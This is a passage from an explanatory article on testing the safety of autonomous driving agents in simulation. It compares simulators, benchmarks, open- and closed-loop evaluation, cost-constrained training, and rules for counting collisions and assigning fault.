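# Evaluating the Safety of Autonomous Driving Agents in Simulation Across Multiple Tasks

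## How driving agents are tested in simulation

A driving agent is software that steers, accelerates and brakes a vehicle instead of a human. Developers test it on tracks and public roads, and also in simulators, which are programs that compute a virtual road, its traffic and what a car's sensors would register there. Simulated crashes injure nobody, and testers can stage rare situations as often as computing resources allow. But every result depends on the simulation designers' choices, such as how other drivers behave and which events count as unsafe.

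In a standard situation in CARLA, a widely used open-source driving simulator, a parked van blocks the lane of the ego vehicle (the usual name for the vehicle that the agent controls). The street has one lane in each direction, so the agent can only pass the van by using the oncoming lane, where other cars are approaching. CARLA's *Traffic Scenarios* lists this as an obstacle that forces a lane change into opposing traffic. In ScenarioRunner, the companion software that stages such situations, it is named ParkedObstacleTwoWays. An agent can fail by pulling out in front of an oncoming car or by clipping the van. It can also fail without a collision, by staying behind the van forever.

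### What an agent takes in and puts out

The rules of CARLA's public competition for driving agents give a fair picture of the inputs an agent receives. According to CARLA's *Get started with Leaderboard 2.1*, an entrant may mount up to eight cameras, two lidars (which measure distance with laser pulses) and four radars, plus satellite positioning, a motion sensor and a speedometer. The agent also receives the route it should follow. At every time step, the simulator sends the agent the latest readings, and the agent returns one control command that sets the steering, throttle and brake.

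Many agents output a planned path, a series of points for the next few seconds, and a separate controller converts it into steering and pedal commands. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, describes paths as the dominant output in current research, partly because a tester can check a path for collisions or road departures before the car follows it. According to the survey, the choice of controller can hide an agent's weaknesses.

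*Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) examined the default controller of Bench2Drive, a popular set of CARLA test routes. In some scenarios, the controller replaced the agent's steering with an angle towards the next route point in more than half of all frames. At the parked van, this can reduce the swerve the car needs to get around it. When the researchers switched the replacement off and reran ten routes, the driving score of one well-known agent, UniAD, fell from 53.42 to 19.76, while that of another, VAD, barely changed (52.37 to 52.49). A dummy agent that used no sensor data and drove towards the route points at 5 metres per second scored 48.57. Evaluators therefore need to know which component steered the car before they credit the agent with the result.

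Some agents don't use sensors. *Learning by Cheating* (2019) popularised the term "privileged agent" for one that reads the simulator's true state: the exact lanes, the status of the traffic lights, and the vehicles and pedestrians nearby. Researchers mostly use privileged agents as teachers for camera-based agents, which learn to imitate their driving. Privileged agents have a large advantage over camera-based ones. For example, they can know the position and speed of an oncoming car hidden behind a van, which a camera-based agent would have to edge out to see.

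*LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth et al., 2025) gives a sense of how much privileged information helps. On Bench2Drive's short routes, its privileged expert finished 96.6% of runs without an infraction, compared with 86.8% for its best sensor-based agent. On long routes through a town where the sensor-based agent had never trained, that agent's distance-adjusted driving score was 4.04, while an older privileged expert scored 58.50. A privileged agent's low crash rate is therefore evidence about planning with perfect perception, which no real car has. Even a privileged agent, which knows where other cars are, usually doesn't know what their drivers intend to do.

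### One step of the simulation

Simulated time advances in small fixed steps. *Foundations*, part of the documentation for the CARLA simulator, recommends running agents in synchronous mode, in which the simulator waits for a signal (a "tick") before computing the next step. Its example uses steps of 0.05 seconds, or twenty per simulated second. Without the wait, a slow agent would lose or mix up sensor data, and a crash might reflect the computer's speed rather than the agent's driving.

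At the parked van, one step goes roughly like this:

1. A renderer computes what each sensor would register: the back of the van, and a strip of the oncoming lane beside it.
2. The agent takes in these readings and returns a control, or a path that the controller converts into one. Say it steers left with light throttle.
3. A physics model moves the ego vehicle accordingly. At 5 metres per second it covers 25 centimetres.
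4. A traffic model moves everybody else. An oncoming car at 10 metres per second comes half a metre closer.
5. A monitor checks the new positions and logs any event on its list.

Then the renderer draws the scene from the new positions and the cycle repeats. Simulators differ in how they order or overlap these parts, but what each part does is fairly standard. AlpaSim, an open-source simulator from NVIDIA, runs the driver, renderer, controller, physics and traffic as separate programs, so a tester can replace one without changing the others.

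Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, write the movement part as two equations. With $\mathbf{m}$ for the map, $\mathbf{x}$ for the recent positions and speeds of everyone in the scene, $\pi$ for the agent and $\mathcal{C}$ for the controller, the next state of the ego vehicle is

$$s^{0}_{t+1} = \mathcal{C}(\pi(\mathbf{m}, \mathbf{x})),$$

and a traffic model $\mathcal{F}$ produces the next states of the other $N-1$ road users from the same information:

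$$\{s^{i}_{t+1}\}_{i=1}^{N-1} = \mathcal{F}(\mathbf{m}, \mathbf{x}).$$

The new states become part of $\mathbf{x}$ at the next step, which is how a small steering error turns into a different situation two seconds later.

The monitor is often simple. *RECAST* (2026) counts a collision when the boxes around two vehicles overlap as seen from above. According to the *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, CARLA's competition also logs events such as running a red light or a stop sign. These records do not show where a failure began. *RECAST* put one unchanged agent through the same staged encounters with different methods of drawing the other vehicle, and the outcomes differed, so some simulated crashes may start with a badly drawn car.

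### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

The cycle above is a closed-loop test because the agent's actions move the ego vehicle and affect what it encounters next. In an open-loop test, the tester feeds the agent sensor data recorded on a real drive and compares the agent's planned path with the path the human driver took. The agent's plan doesn't affect the next frame, which always comes from the recording.

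If the agent plans a path that passes 30 centimetres too close to the van, an open-loop test records a 30-centimetre error, but the next frame still shows the view from the human driver's safe position. In a closed-loop test, the car ends up 30 centimetres too close to the van, and the agent has to recover from there. An open-loop test can also penalise a safe plan, for example when the human waited for an oncoming car but the agent would have gone ahead through an ample gap.

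Open-loop tests are still popular because they take few resources to run and are repeatable. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected published results for agents tested in both open and closed loop. Across seven agents, the distance between the planned and recorded paths had no significant correlation with closed-loop driving score. UniAD had the smallest distance of the seven but the second-worst driving score.

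A score based on collisions, road departures and progress along the planned path did much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight agents. That is encouraging, but eight is a small sample, and some agents still changed rank. The agent that came third on the open-loop score came fifth in closed-loop driving. I would not accept the open-loop score as a substitute for closed-loop results in a claim about crashes.

 

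Some tests fall between open-loop and closed-loop testing. In the first version of NAVSIM, for instance, the agent plans once from real recorded images, and the simulator then runs that plan for four seconds with no further input from the agent. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats this as open-loop testing with better metrics, while Peng and colleagues list NAVSIM among closed-loop benchmarks. The label matters less than whether the agent gets new observations that reflect its own earlier actions, and for how long.

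### Replayed and reactive traffic

In a closed-loop test, the other road users may still not react to the ego vehicle. *Lao Siji* (2026) describes an AlpaSim competition track in which the agent drives in closed loop at ten steps per second while all other road users replay a recording. If the agent pulls out around the van a second earlier than the human did, an oncoming car will follow its recorded course instead of braking, and may drive straight into the ego vehicle.

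*ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the ego vehicle collides with replayed traffic when it departs from its recorded course. In each of 2,636 recorded scenes, the researchers gave the ego vehicle a different but plausible course while the other road users repeated their recorded movements. The ego vehicle collided with another road user in 83.46% of the scenes. The researchers had picked scenes and courses that would create conflict, so the figure does not estimate the usual rate, but it shows that many collisions in replayed traffic are poor evidence of how well the agent drives.

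Reactive traffic responds to the ego vehicle. It commonly follows a fixed rule, the Intelligent Driver Model. *Driving is a Game* (2025) describes each car as following the centre of its lane and accelerating unless it is near its desired speed or too close to the vehicle ahead. These cars can brake, but they cannot move towards the kerb to make room for an oncoming driver who is passing a van, as a human driver often would. A newer approach replaces the rule with a model trained on recorded traffic. Peng and colleagues tested the same planner with both, and it collided in 2.33% of cases with rule-based traffic and 1.45% with their learned traffic.

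Reactive traffic also biases tests, since an agent that forces its way into the oncoming lane may look safe only because every simulated driver brakes in time. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* that popular simulators still rely mostly on simple rules or replay, and that neither captures the range of human behaviour.

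### Scenarios, tasks and runs

A scenario is a staged traffic situation, such as the parked van with a given stream of oncoming cars. A run, or episode, is one execution of a route or scenario from start to end, and it may include more than one scenario. Bench2Drive's routes are about 150 metres long and contain one scenario each. The long routes on which Nguyen and colleagues tested their agents average 12.39 kilometres and contain roughly a hundred scenarios each, so a failure rate of one run in ten means something very different there than it does in Bench2Drive.

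One run is also not enough to establish how an agent handles a scenario. NVIDIA shows four AlpaSim runs that start from the same state but unfold differently because the ego vehicle or the other road users moved differently. For this reason, CARLA's competition software has a setting for how many times to repeat each route.

A task is a group of scenarios that require the same kind of driving, and each task gets its own result. One task could be using the oncoming lane to pass a parked van, a construction site or an accident, and another could be merging onto a motorway. Some researchers instead define tasks by road layout and traffic density. Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CDCP*, define nine tasks this way in MetaDrive, a lightweight driving simulator.

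### Reward, cost and the cost limit

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. After each step, the agent receives a numerical reward, which in driving usually reflects progress along the route. A training algorithm adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward over time. The resulting rule for choosing actions is the agent's policy.

It is hard to make an agent drive safely through reward alone. Suppose that passing the van earns 10 points, crashing loses 20, and waiting earns nothing. A policy that crashes on one attempt in ten still averages 7 points per attempt, so training will favour it over waiting. A designer can raise the penalty for crashing, but has to guess how large it needs to be.

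The constrained decision problem keeps the two concerns apart. Alongside the reward $r_t$, the simulator hands out a cost $c_t$ whenever the agent does something unsafe, say 1 for each collision. The designer then sets a cost limit $\bar{c}$, and training looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} c_t\right] \le \bar{c}.$$

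The goal is to collect as much reward as possible on average while keeping the average total cost per run at or below the limit. $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less.

The limit applies to the average cost across runs, so a single run can far exceed it. With a limit of 1, ninety-nine runs with no cost and one with a cost of 100 are acceptable (ignoring $\gamma$). The average also depends on how often each situation occurs in training. If the parked van appears in one run out of fifty, an agent that crashes there every time adds only 0.02 to the average cost, well below a limit of 0.1.

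Discounting weakens the limit further. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and twenty steps per second, a collision ten seconds into the run counts for about 13% as much as one at the start. The cost also includes only the events the designer specified, so if it counts only contact, passing within ten centimetres of an oncoming car adds nothing to it.

To train an agent on several tasks, Guan and colleagues maximise the average reward across all tasks while setting a separate safety limit for each. An agent therefore can't offset dangerous driving in one task with safe driving in another, though each limit still applies to an average within its task. Training does not guarantee that an agent will meet these limits, so its compliance needs to be measured. When they adapted existing single-task methods to their nine tasks, some far exceeded the limits, while others met them but gave up much of the reward.

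### What the evaluator has to establish

Suppose a developer reports that an agent with a cost limit hits fewer oncoming cars at the parked van than the previous version did. The first question is whether unsafe events really fell or a few runs happened to go well. If they fell, the second is whether the cost limit caused the drop, since the new version may also have trained for longer or used a different controller. If the cost limit was the cause, the third is whether it would also help on real roads, where oncoming drivers don't replay recordings or follow simple rules. The order matters because there is no point in explaining a drop that did not happen, or in expecting the cost limit to help on real roads if something else caused the drop.

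## Choosing the simulator and the test scenarios

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether the agent with the cost limit hits fewer oncoming cars at the parked van. What the evaluator can learn from the test depends on four choices: what the simulator draws, whether other drivers react, how long the routes are, and where the scenarios come from. Most evaluators make all four at once by picking a ready-made benchmark, a fixed set of scenarios with its own scoring rules. This saves a lot of work, but the benchmark's designers may have built it to answer a different question.

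### Boxes, game graphics or rebuilt streets

The simplest simulators draw no images. The agent receives a map and a list of boxes, each with a position and a speed. *Bench2Drive* (Jia, Yang et al., 2024) notes that nuPlan, a benchmark whose scenes come from recorded drives, works this way. MetaDrive usually gives the agent distances to nearby objects, much as an idealised lidar would. Such simulators run fast, so they suit reinforcement learning, which needs millions of steps.

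Simulators that give the agent a list of objects leave out most of what makes perception difficult. *Software-Hardware Co-Optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) names sensor noise, blind spots and delay among the things missing from nuPlan. Like a privileged agent's input, the list includes cars hidden behind a van unless the tester removes them, so a good result is little evidence that the agent perceives well.

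CARLA renders whole towns with a game engine, so a camera-based agent can drive in it, and a car hidden behind a van doesn't appear in the camera image. But the images look like a video game, so developers usually train a separate version of their agent on them. The test results then apply to that version, not to the one they would put in a car.

CARLA tests can also miss the effects of slow computation. In synchronous mode the simulator waits for the agent, so an agent that takes half a second to respond is not penalised, although a real car at 10 metres per second would travel 5 metres in that time. Ji and colleagues note that Bench2Drive has this limitation, and they built a CARLA-based test that measures how delay affects driving.

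NVIDIA's AlpaSim rebuilds real streets from sensor logs. NVIDIA's *Scaling Neural Reconstruction for Closed-Loop Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* describes turning driving logs into "Gaussian splats", clouds of small, soft-edged blobs that reproduce the recorded scene. Software can then redraw the street from positions the original car never occupied. This works best near the recorded path, because the cameras captured nothing outside their view.

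The scoring reflects this limit. *Grounding What Shapes the Plan* (Cho, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ran tests in AlpaSim and stopped evaluating a scene once the ego vehicle was 4 metres from the human's path. If the human waited behind the van and the agent moves over by a full lane, typically about 3.5 metres, the agent has nearly reached that cutoff. AlpaSim is therefore better for testing perception on a course close to the human's than for testing a safe manoeuvre that the human didn't attempt.

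### Replayed or reactive traffic

Replayed traffic is adequate for testing whether an agent stays on the road or notices a stopped car ahead. Reactive traffic is better for the parked-van scenario, where the outcome depends on how the oncoming driver responds. Both kinds can mislead, so evaluators should run the same scenarios with both when possible. If the cost limit reduces collisions only in reactive traffic, where other drivers can brake, the agent is relying on those drivers to be cautious.

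The choice also influences how developers build agents. The replayed-traffic track of AlpaSim's competition penalises slow driving. *Lao Siji*, which came third on that track, trained its agent to correct its steering but never gave it a training target that slowed it down, and noted that this separation suits replayed traffic. A rule-based layer handled braking. Later tests may use other traffic, since NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* (2026) announced a learned traffic model that reacts to the ego vehicle, as part of a training system built on AlpaSim.

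### Why Bench2Drive uses short routes

The CARLA Leaderboard, CARLA's public competition, tests agents on routes of 7 to 10 kilometres with many scenarios. Until 2025, an agent's score was the percentage of the route it completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction. Jia and colleagues give an example of three runs that each complete 90% of the route but run zero, one and two red lights. With a factor of 0.7 per light, they score 90, 63 and 44.1. Running one red light lowers the score by 27 points, so two equally good agents can get very different scores by chance. At the time, every entrant scored below 10 out of 100, which made them hard to tell apart.

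According to CARLA, entrants discovered that the multiplication also let them score higher by stopping partway, because driving on risked losing more points to penalties than it would gain. Version 2.1, in use since March 2025, changed the penalties to remove this advantage. The routes and scenarios stayed the same, but CARLA advises against comparing version 2.1 scores with those from version 2.0.

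Jia and colleagues replaced the long drive with 220 short routes, each containing a single scenario. The routes cover 44 scenario types, with five routes per type set in different towns and weather. A crash at the van now affects one short route instead of a ten-kilometre run, and the evaluator can see which type of scenario caused it. The benchmark also reports a separate result for each of five skills: merging, overtaking, emergency braking, giving way and obeying traffic signs.

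These groups are small. Overtaking covers nine scenario types, including the parked van, with 45 routes in total. Giving way covers two types and ten routes, so one route changes that result by 10 percentage points. The van scenario has only five routes, so an evaluation focused mainly on it would need many more versions, with different gaps, speeds and weather.

Short routes also make it hard to tell strong agents apart, a less obvious drawback that grows as agents improve. Suppose one agent handles 95% of scenarios correctly and another handles 99%, with each scenario independent of the others. On short routes they succeed 95% and 99% of the time, which looks close. On a route with a hundred scenarios, the first gets through without a failure 0.6% of the time and the second 37% of the time. Long routes can therefore separate strong agents very well, though they were nearly useless for comparing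 the weak agents of 2024.

Agents have improved a lot since then. In the original Bench2Drive results, UniAD completed 16.36% of routes successfully, compared with 86.8% for the best sensor-based agent from Nguyen and colleagues. But that agent did badly on long routes. Short routes also miss problems that build up over a drive, such as reaching the van in the wrong position because the previous scenario went badly. I would now use short routes to find out which scenarios an agent fails, and long routes to check whether it can handle several scenarios in a row.

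### Written, recorded and generated scenarios

Many staged scenarios start from crash statistics. CARLA bases its scenarios on a classification from NHTSA, the US road safety agency. *MDrive* (Coscoy, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) combines NHTSA's pre-crash types with real-world data to make 225 scenarios for vehicles that communicate with each other. Hand-written scenarios give the evaluator control, for example to shorten the gap between oncoming cars by ten metres without changing anything else. But they can only contain what their author thought of, and developers who know the script can prepare for it.

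Recorded scenarios include events that no scenario author would invent, but most driving is uneventful. Jia and colleagues report that about 75% of the validation frames in nuScenes, a popular recorded dataset, only require the car to keep driving straight. A model that received only the car's own motion could match complex sensor-based agents on path error in this dataset.

Selecting difficult moments helps reveal large differences between agents that score almost the same on a standard test. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* collected NAVSIM results in which the agents EponaV2 and SpanVLA scored 90.4 and 90.3 on the standard test, but 52.0 and 40.1 on a harder selection called navhard.

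Software can also generate scenarios. *Gen-NCAP*, by Li, Wang and colleagues, presents 300 such scenarios covering eight types of rare, dangerous situation. Their system takes a text description, generates 3D objects, places them in an existing scene and cleans up the resulting video. This reduces manual work and makes unusual cases easier to cover.

Some scenario generators search for failures. In the van scenario, one might vary the speed of an oncoming car and the moment it appears, and keep the combinations that cause a crash. This finds weaknesses quickly, but the failure rate on those scenarios can't be used to estimate how often the agent would crash in ordinary traffic, because the search discarded the cases where the agent drove well.

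Searching for failures can also make a comparison between agents unfair. If the scenarios came from a search for the old agent's failures, the new agent will probably do better on them even if it is no safer overall, because nobody searched for its weaknesses. The evaluator can avoid this by searching against both agents equally and testing both on the combined set.

### Six common options

The table compares six widely used options. Two of them, CARLA and MetaDrive, are general simulators in which evaluators often build their own tests, so the CARLA row describes the CARLA competition.

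| Option | What the agent receives | Other traffic | Size | Main output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA Leaderboard | Game-engine sensor data | Reactive, rule-based | Routes of 7–10 km with many scenarios each | Driving score and infractions |
| Bench2Drive | Game-engine sensor data | Reactive, rule-based | 220 routes of about 150 m | Driving score, success rate, five skill results |
| nuPlan | Boxes and a map | Replayed or rule-based | 1,118 scenes of 15 s in a common test set, Val14 | Score for collisions, progress and comfort |
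| NAVSIM, first version | Real recorded sensor data | Replayed | About 12,000 moments, one 4 s plan each | Score for collisions, road keeping, progress and comfort |
| MetaDrive | Usually simulated distance readings | Reactive, rule-based | No fixed set; it can generate new roads without limit | Reward, cost, success rate |
| AlpaSim | Camera images of rebuilt streets | Replayed in the competition's main track | 913 scenes in a public suite | Collisions, road departures and progress |

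For the question about the cost limit, I would start in MetaDrive or a similar simulator, because training there takes little compute and it already reports cost. If the effect holds up, I would use CARLA to test whether it persists when the agent has to detect the oncoming car itself. AlpaSim can then add realistic images. NAVSIM would be a weak choice, because the agent plans only once per scene.

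The benchmarks differ in how much room recent top scores leave for improvement. In June 2026, AlignDrive led the public table on CARLA's *Bench2Drive* page with a driving score of 89.07. That table is incomplete, since *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* lists TakeVLA at 89.72 with a success rate of 73.73%. The agent from Nguyen and colleagues has a clearly higher success rate than TakeVLA. On NAVSIM's first version, the same survey lists EvaDrive at 94.9.

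AlpaSim is still far from saturated. Cho and colleagues ran eight agents once through each of the 913 public scenes. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 Super had the lowest rate of at-fault collisions, at 8.4% of scenes, but it also left the road in 14.7%. *Lao Siji* averaged 0.907 out of 1 on a different set of 433 scenes, with about 30 at-fault collisions or road departures. Its developers had used those scenes to choose between versions of their agent, so the score is probably somewhat inflated.

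MetaDrive has no comparable ranking, since researchers typically define their own tasks in it.

### Does a good NAVSIM score predict good closed-loop driving?

NAVSIM takes much less compute to run than Bench2Drive, so it would be useful if its results also held on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between NAVSIM's overall score and Bench2Drive's driving score for eight agents, the only ones of 15 with complete scores on both. Their measure, Spearman's rank correlation, is 1 if two scores put the agents in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

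| Agent | NAVSIM collision measure | NAVSIM progress | NAVSIM overall score | Bench2Drive driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseDriveV2 | 98.5 | 88.6 | 92.0 | 89.15 |
| DriveSuprim | 98.6 | 91.3 | 93.5 | 83.02 |
| VADv2 | 98.3 | 82.3 | 89.3 | 76.15 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 98.1 | 81.8 | 88.6 | 73.86 |
| SafeDrive | 99.5 | 84.3 | 91.6 | 66.77 |
| WoTE | 98.5 | 81.9 | 88.3 | 61.71 |
| Hydra-MDP | 98.3 | 78.7 | 86.5 | 59.95 |
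| UniAD | 97.8 | 78.8 | 83.4 | 45.81 |

Among the components of NAVSIM's overall score, progress had the highest correlation with the Bench2Drive driving score (0.83), followed by staying on the road (0.71) and time to collision (0.59). The collision measure had the lowest (0.45). Time to collision is how soon the ego vehicle would hit something if all road users kept their current speed and direction. Higher scores are better for every measure.

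The study compared NAVSIM's collision measure with a closed-loop driving score that starts from the share of the route completed, so the score favors agents that make good progress by design. The study did not compare collision rates in NAVSIM with those in closed loop, so we can't conclude from it that the two are only weakly related.

The collision measure also varies little between agents. Seven of the eight score between 97.8 and 98.6, while progress scores range from 78.7 to 91.3. Tiny differences therefore determine the agents' order on the collision measure. Leaving out one agent, SafeDrive, raises the correlation from 0.45 to about 0.67 for the collision measure and from 0.83 to 0.89 for progress.

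#### The SafeDrive reversal

SafeDrive had the best results of the eight agents for collisions, staying on the road and time to collision. As mentioned earlier, it came third in open loop but fifth in closed loop, where it completed 42.4% of routes successfully. According to Wang and colleagues, it dropped because it drives so defensively that it collects penalties for slowness and runs out of time, which NAVSIM's four-second plans can't show.

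The evidence doesn't fit well with low progress as the reason SafeDrive did worse in closed loop, though it is possible in principle. Wang and colleagues say they used Bench2Drive's own scoring rules for this comparison, and those rules don't count slow driving in the driving score and relax the time limit. SafeDrive also made more progress in NAVSIM (84.3) than VADv2 (82.3) and Hydra-NeXt (81.8), yet both did better than SafeDrive in closed loop. If low progress were the reason, it should have lowered their results more.

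Other explanations are possible. SafeDrive may recover badly from its own small errors, or lose more than the others when a controller turns its path into steering. It may also have learned less well from CARLA's images. A log of what ended each failed route would help greatly in identifying the cause. If most failures were timeouts, caution would be the likely cause, whereas collisions would suggest a different one.

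Wang and colleagues also suggest a more general reason why the benchmarks disagree, which they call the snowball effect. An agent that drives slightly too slowly falls only a little behind in four seconds, but on a longer route it may miss a green light and fall further behind. Position errors can grow similarly. In *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), three agents had nearly equal path errors in open loop, but in closed loop UniAD's error became much larger as it predicted further ahead.

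#### How far to trust the correlation

The sample is small, and most of the published driving scores come from a single run. Wang and colleagues put the variation between runs of the same agent at about 5 points. Hydra-NeXt and VADv2 are 2.29 points apart, so another run could easily reverse their ranking. The agents also differ in their cameras, network size and training data, any of which might affect both scores.

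*Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* lists three other agents with scores on both benchmarks. EvaDrive scored 94.9 on NAVSIM and 64.96 on Bench2Drive, DriveDPO scored 90.0 and 62.02, and AutoVLA scored 89.1 and 78.84. Adding them to the original eight lowers the correlation from 0.90 to 0.63. The survey doesn't establish that each agent had the same configuration on both benchmarks, which Wang and colleagues required, so 0.63 isn't a better estimate. But the drop shows that the correlation depends heavily on which agents are included.

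Results on AlpaSim call for similar caution. *Lao Siji* tested several agents there with their published weights unchanged. DrivoR scored higher than Openpilot, a driver-assistance system, on NAVSIM (93.7 to 82.0) but slightly lower on AlpaSim (0.349 to 0.377), where Openpilot ran with a speed-control layer that *Lao Siji* added. Neither agent had trained in AlpaSim.

Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler score that multiplies the NAVSIM measures for collisions, road keeping and progress. It matched the full score's correlation of 0.90, but so did the sum of road keeping and progress alone. The collision measure therefore did not improve the correlation in this sample, which is a good reason not to use the correlation as evidence about crashes.

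NAVSIM may be more useful for comparing versions of one agent. Wang and colleagues cite Waymo research that found a regular relationship between open-loop error and closed-loop failures within one family of models as data and computing power grew. The relationship did not hold between families. A developer could therefore use NAVSIM to discard weak versions of an agent early.

### Checking that a scenario can be solved

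A crash is only evidence against an agent if some driver could have avoided it. At the van, suppose the ego vehicle must travel $L$ metres in the oncoming lane at speed $v_e$, while oncoming cars approach at speed $v_o$ and don't slow down. When it pulls out, the clear distance ahead must be at least

$$D = L\left(1 + \frac{v_o}{v_e}\right).$$

With $L = 25$ metres, an ego speed of 5 metres per second and oncoming cars at 10 metres per second, the agent needs a gap of 75 metres. If the cars are 60 metres apart, it cannot pass safely at that speed. An agent that arrives at 10 metres per second just as a gap opens can get through, because it needs only 50 metres. So whether the scenario has a solution can depend on what the agent did earlier, and an agent that has already stopped behind the van may have no safe way past it.

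Some test runs fail for technical reasons. NVIDIA's *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge* (2026) reports that in 10 of 1,485 public nuPlan scenarios, the software can pick the wrong lane for the route and stop before the agent runs. The challenge's private competition scenes don't have this problem. Jia and colleagues gave a score of zero to routes where an agent drove to a place that crashed CARLA. Evaluators should record such cases separately, because they aren't traffic accidents.

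A sensible check for recorded scenes is to send the ego vehicle along the human driver's path and see whether the scoring software reports a violation. NVIDIA found that this path triggered violations in some of its scenes, and fixed them. In October 2026 it also corrected an error that had wrongly failed agents for leaving their route, then rescored all official results. NAVSIM's second version instead avoids penalising an agent for breaking a rule that the human driver also broke.

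The human path shows that the scenario can be solved with the original timing, but an agent that reaches the van two seconds later than the human did may find no gap in the replayed traffic.

Hand-written and generated scenarios have no recorded human path to test, so designers often use an expert driver instead, usually a privileged agent. When Jia and colleagues built Bench2Drive, the only expert that could solve all 44 scenario types was Think2Drive, which learned to drive by reinforcement learning. PDM-Lite, which follows hand-written rules, became available after the benchmark's release.

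A rule-based expert can fail a scenario that has a solution. Its rules might require a larger gap than necessary, or prevent it from edging out to discourage an oncoming driver. Even the privileged expert from Nguyen and colleagues failed to finish about 3% of Bench2Drive runs without an infraction. We can't tell from those failures alone whether the routes were impossible or the expert drove badly.

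An expert can also pass a scenario that is unfair to the agent under test. It may brake for a pedestrian still hidden behind the van, while a camera-based agent sees the pedestrian only when it is too late to stop. The scenario is still fair if the agent could have stopped by approaching more cautiously. Otherwise, the expert's success shows only that a driver able to detect the hidden pedestrian could pass.

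It is better to use several checks of whether a scenario can be solved than to rely on one expert. If any of a few experts with different driving styles succeeds, the scenario can be solved at least with privileged information. When traffic is replayed, the evaluator knows every vehicle's future position and can also search many possible courses for a solution. For camera-based agents, a human driving in the simulator with the same views is a fairer comparison, and Coscoy and colleagues include human-in-the-loop tools.

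The evaluator should run these checks before testing either version of the agent, and report results with and without the doubtful scenarios. Otherwise, the evaluator may be tempted to call a scenario impossible only after the new agent has failed it.

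## Deciding what counts as an unsafe event

Once both versions of the agent have driven the scenarios, the evaluator needs the number of unsafe events for each. The simulator supplies the position, heading and speed of every road user at each time step, and the evaluator's software applies a series of rules to turn this data into a count. Different rules can produce very different counts from the same run.

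### Detecting contact

Zhang and colleagues' ReactSim-Bench checks for overlapping boxes ten times per simulated second. If the ego vehicle drives at 5 metres per second towards a car coming at 10, the two move 1.5 metres relative to each other between checks, so the benchmark can miss a brief contact. It also rounds the corners of the boxes, so it does not count some slight corner contacts.

Evaluators differ more on what counts as leaving the road. Zhang and colleagues test whether the centre of the vehicle is outside the drivable area. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tests all four corners. If a car 1.8 metres wide drifts sideways off the road, the corner test registers it almost immediately, but the centre test doesn't until 90 centimetres of the car are over the edge. Off-road rates are therefore comparable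 only if the evaluators used the same test.

Some overlaps in recorded scenes are estimation errors, not collisions. The recording car estimates the size and position of everything around it, and a small error can make two closely parked cars overlap for the whole scene. Wang, Xiang and colleagues therefore leave stationary vehicles out of their collision rates for simulated traffic.

When Zhang and colleagues replayed the recorded movements of the surrounding road users, an average of 2.25% of the checks still found one of them overlapping another. Real drivers almost certainly didn't collide that often, so most of these overlaps are probably measurement errors. The best learned traffic models scored 2.22% and 2.23%, so this measure can't show whether they drive any worse than real people.

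Excluding every stationary vehicle from the contact check would miss a collision between the agent and a parked van. It is safer to exclude only pairs that already overlap when the run starts. Zhang and colleagues do something similar for road departures by excluding vehicles that were already off the road at the start, as do Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) in *MDG*.

### Merging repeated contacts

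In a simulation that runs at 20 steps per second, a one-second scrape produces 20 frames with contact. Counting frames would make the scrape look worse than a violent crash that throws the vehicles apart after two frames, so most evaluators merge the frames of one collision into a single event.

Zhang and colleagues count contact between a given vehicle and the ego vehicle only once per scene. This avoids counting one scrape several times, but it also merges separate collisions. If the ego vehicle clips a van, backs off and hits it again five seconds later, the count is still one. Evaluators could instead count renewed contact as a new event if the two vehicles have been apart for some minimum time, such as one second. Any such threshold is somewhat arbitrary, so evaluators should fix it before seeing the results.

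Double counting is another risk. Foretellix's testing software creates a crash record for each object in a collision but raises an issue on only one of them. Counting records instead of issues would double the reported number of collisions.

### Deciding who was at fault

Agents sometimes get hit through no fault of their own, especially in replayed traffic, where the other cars can't brake. Many evaluations therefore report at-fault collisions, but they define fault differently.

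According to Cho and colleagues, AlpaSim's default rule counts a collision as at fault if it involves the front or side of the ego vehicle, but not if the contact is at the rear.

ReactSim-Bench uses position, heading and movement to assign fault in a collision. Its rule is meant to judge the surrounding traffic, but an evaluator can swap the roles and apply it to the ego vehicle. The ego vehicle is then not at fault if it was moving slower than 0.05 metres per second or if the other vehicle was behind it. Otherwise, it is at fault if the other vehicle had stopped, if its own front bumper made the contact, or if the ego vehicle was already off the road.

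NAVSIM includes a measure called "no at-fault collisions", according to *The Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS)*, a copy of its documentation that the user wrl2003 posted. Huang and colleagues list a measure with the same name for nuPlan. Readers can't tell from the name whether a side contact counts, so a report that uses such a measure should state the rule.

A different approach is to ask whether a good driver would have avoided the crash. The UN regulation on automated lane keeping, R157, describes a "careful and competent" driver for this purpose. In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) attribute a collision to the agent if a computer model of that driver would have avoided it in the same encounter.

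The rules disagree in situations that are easy to imagine:

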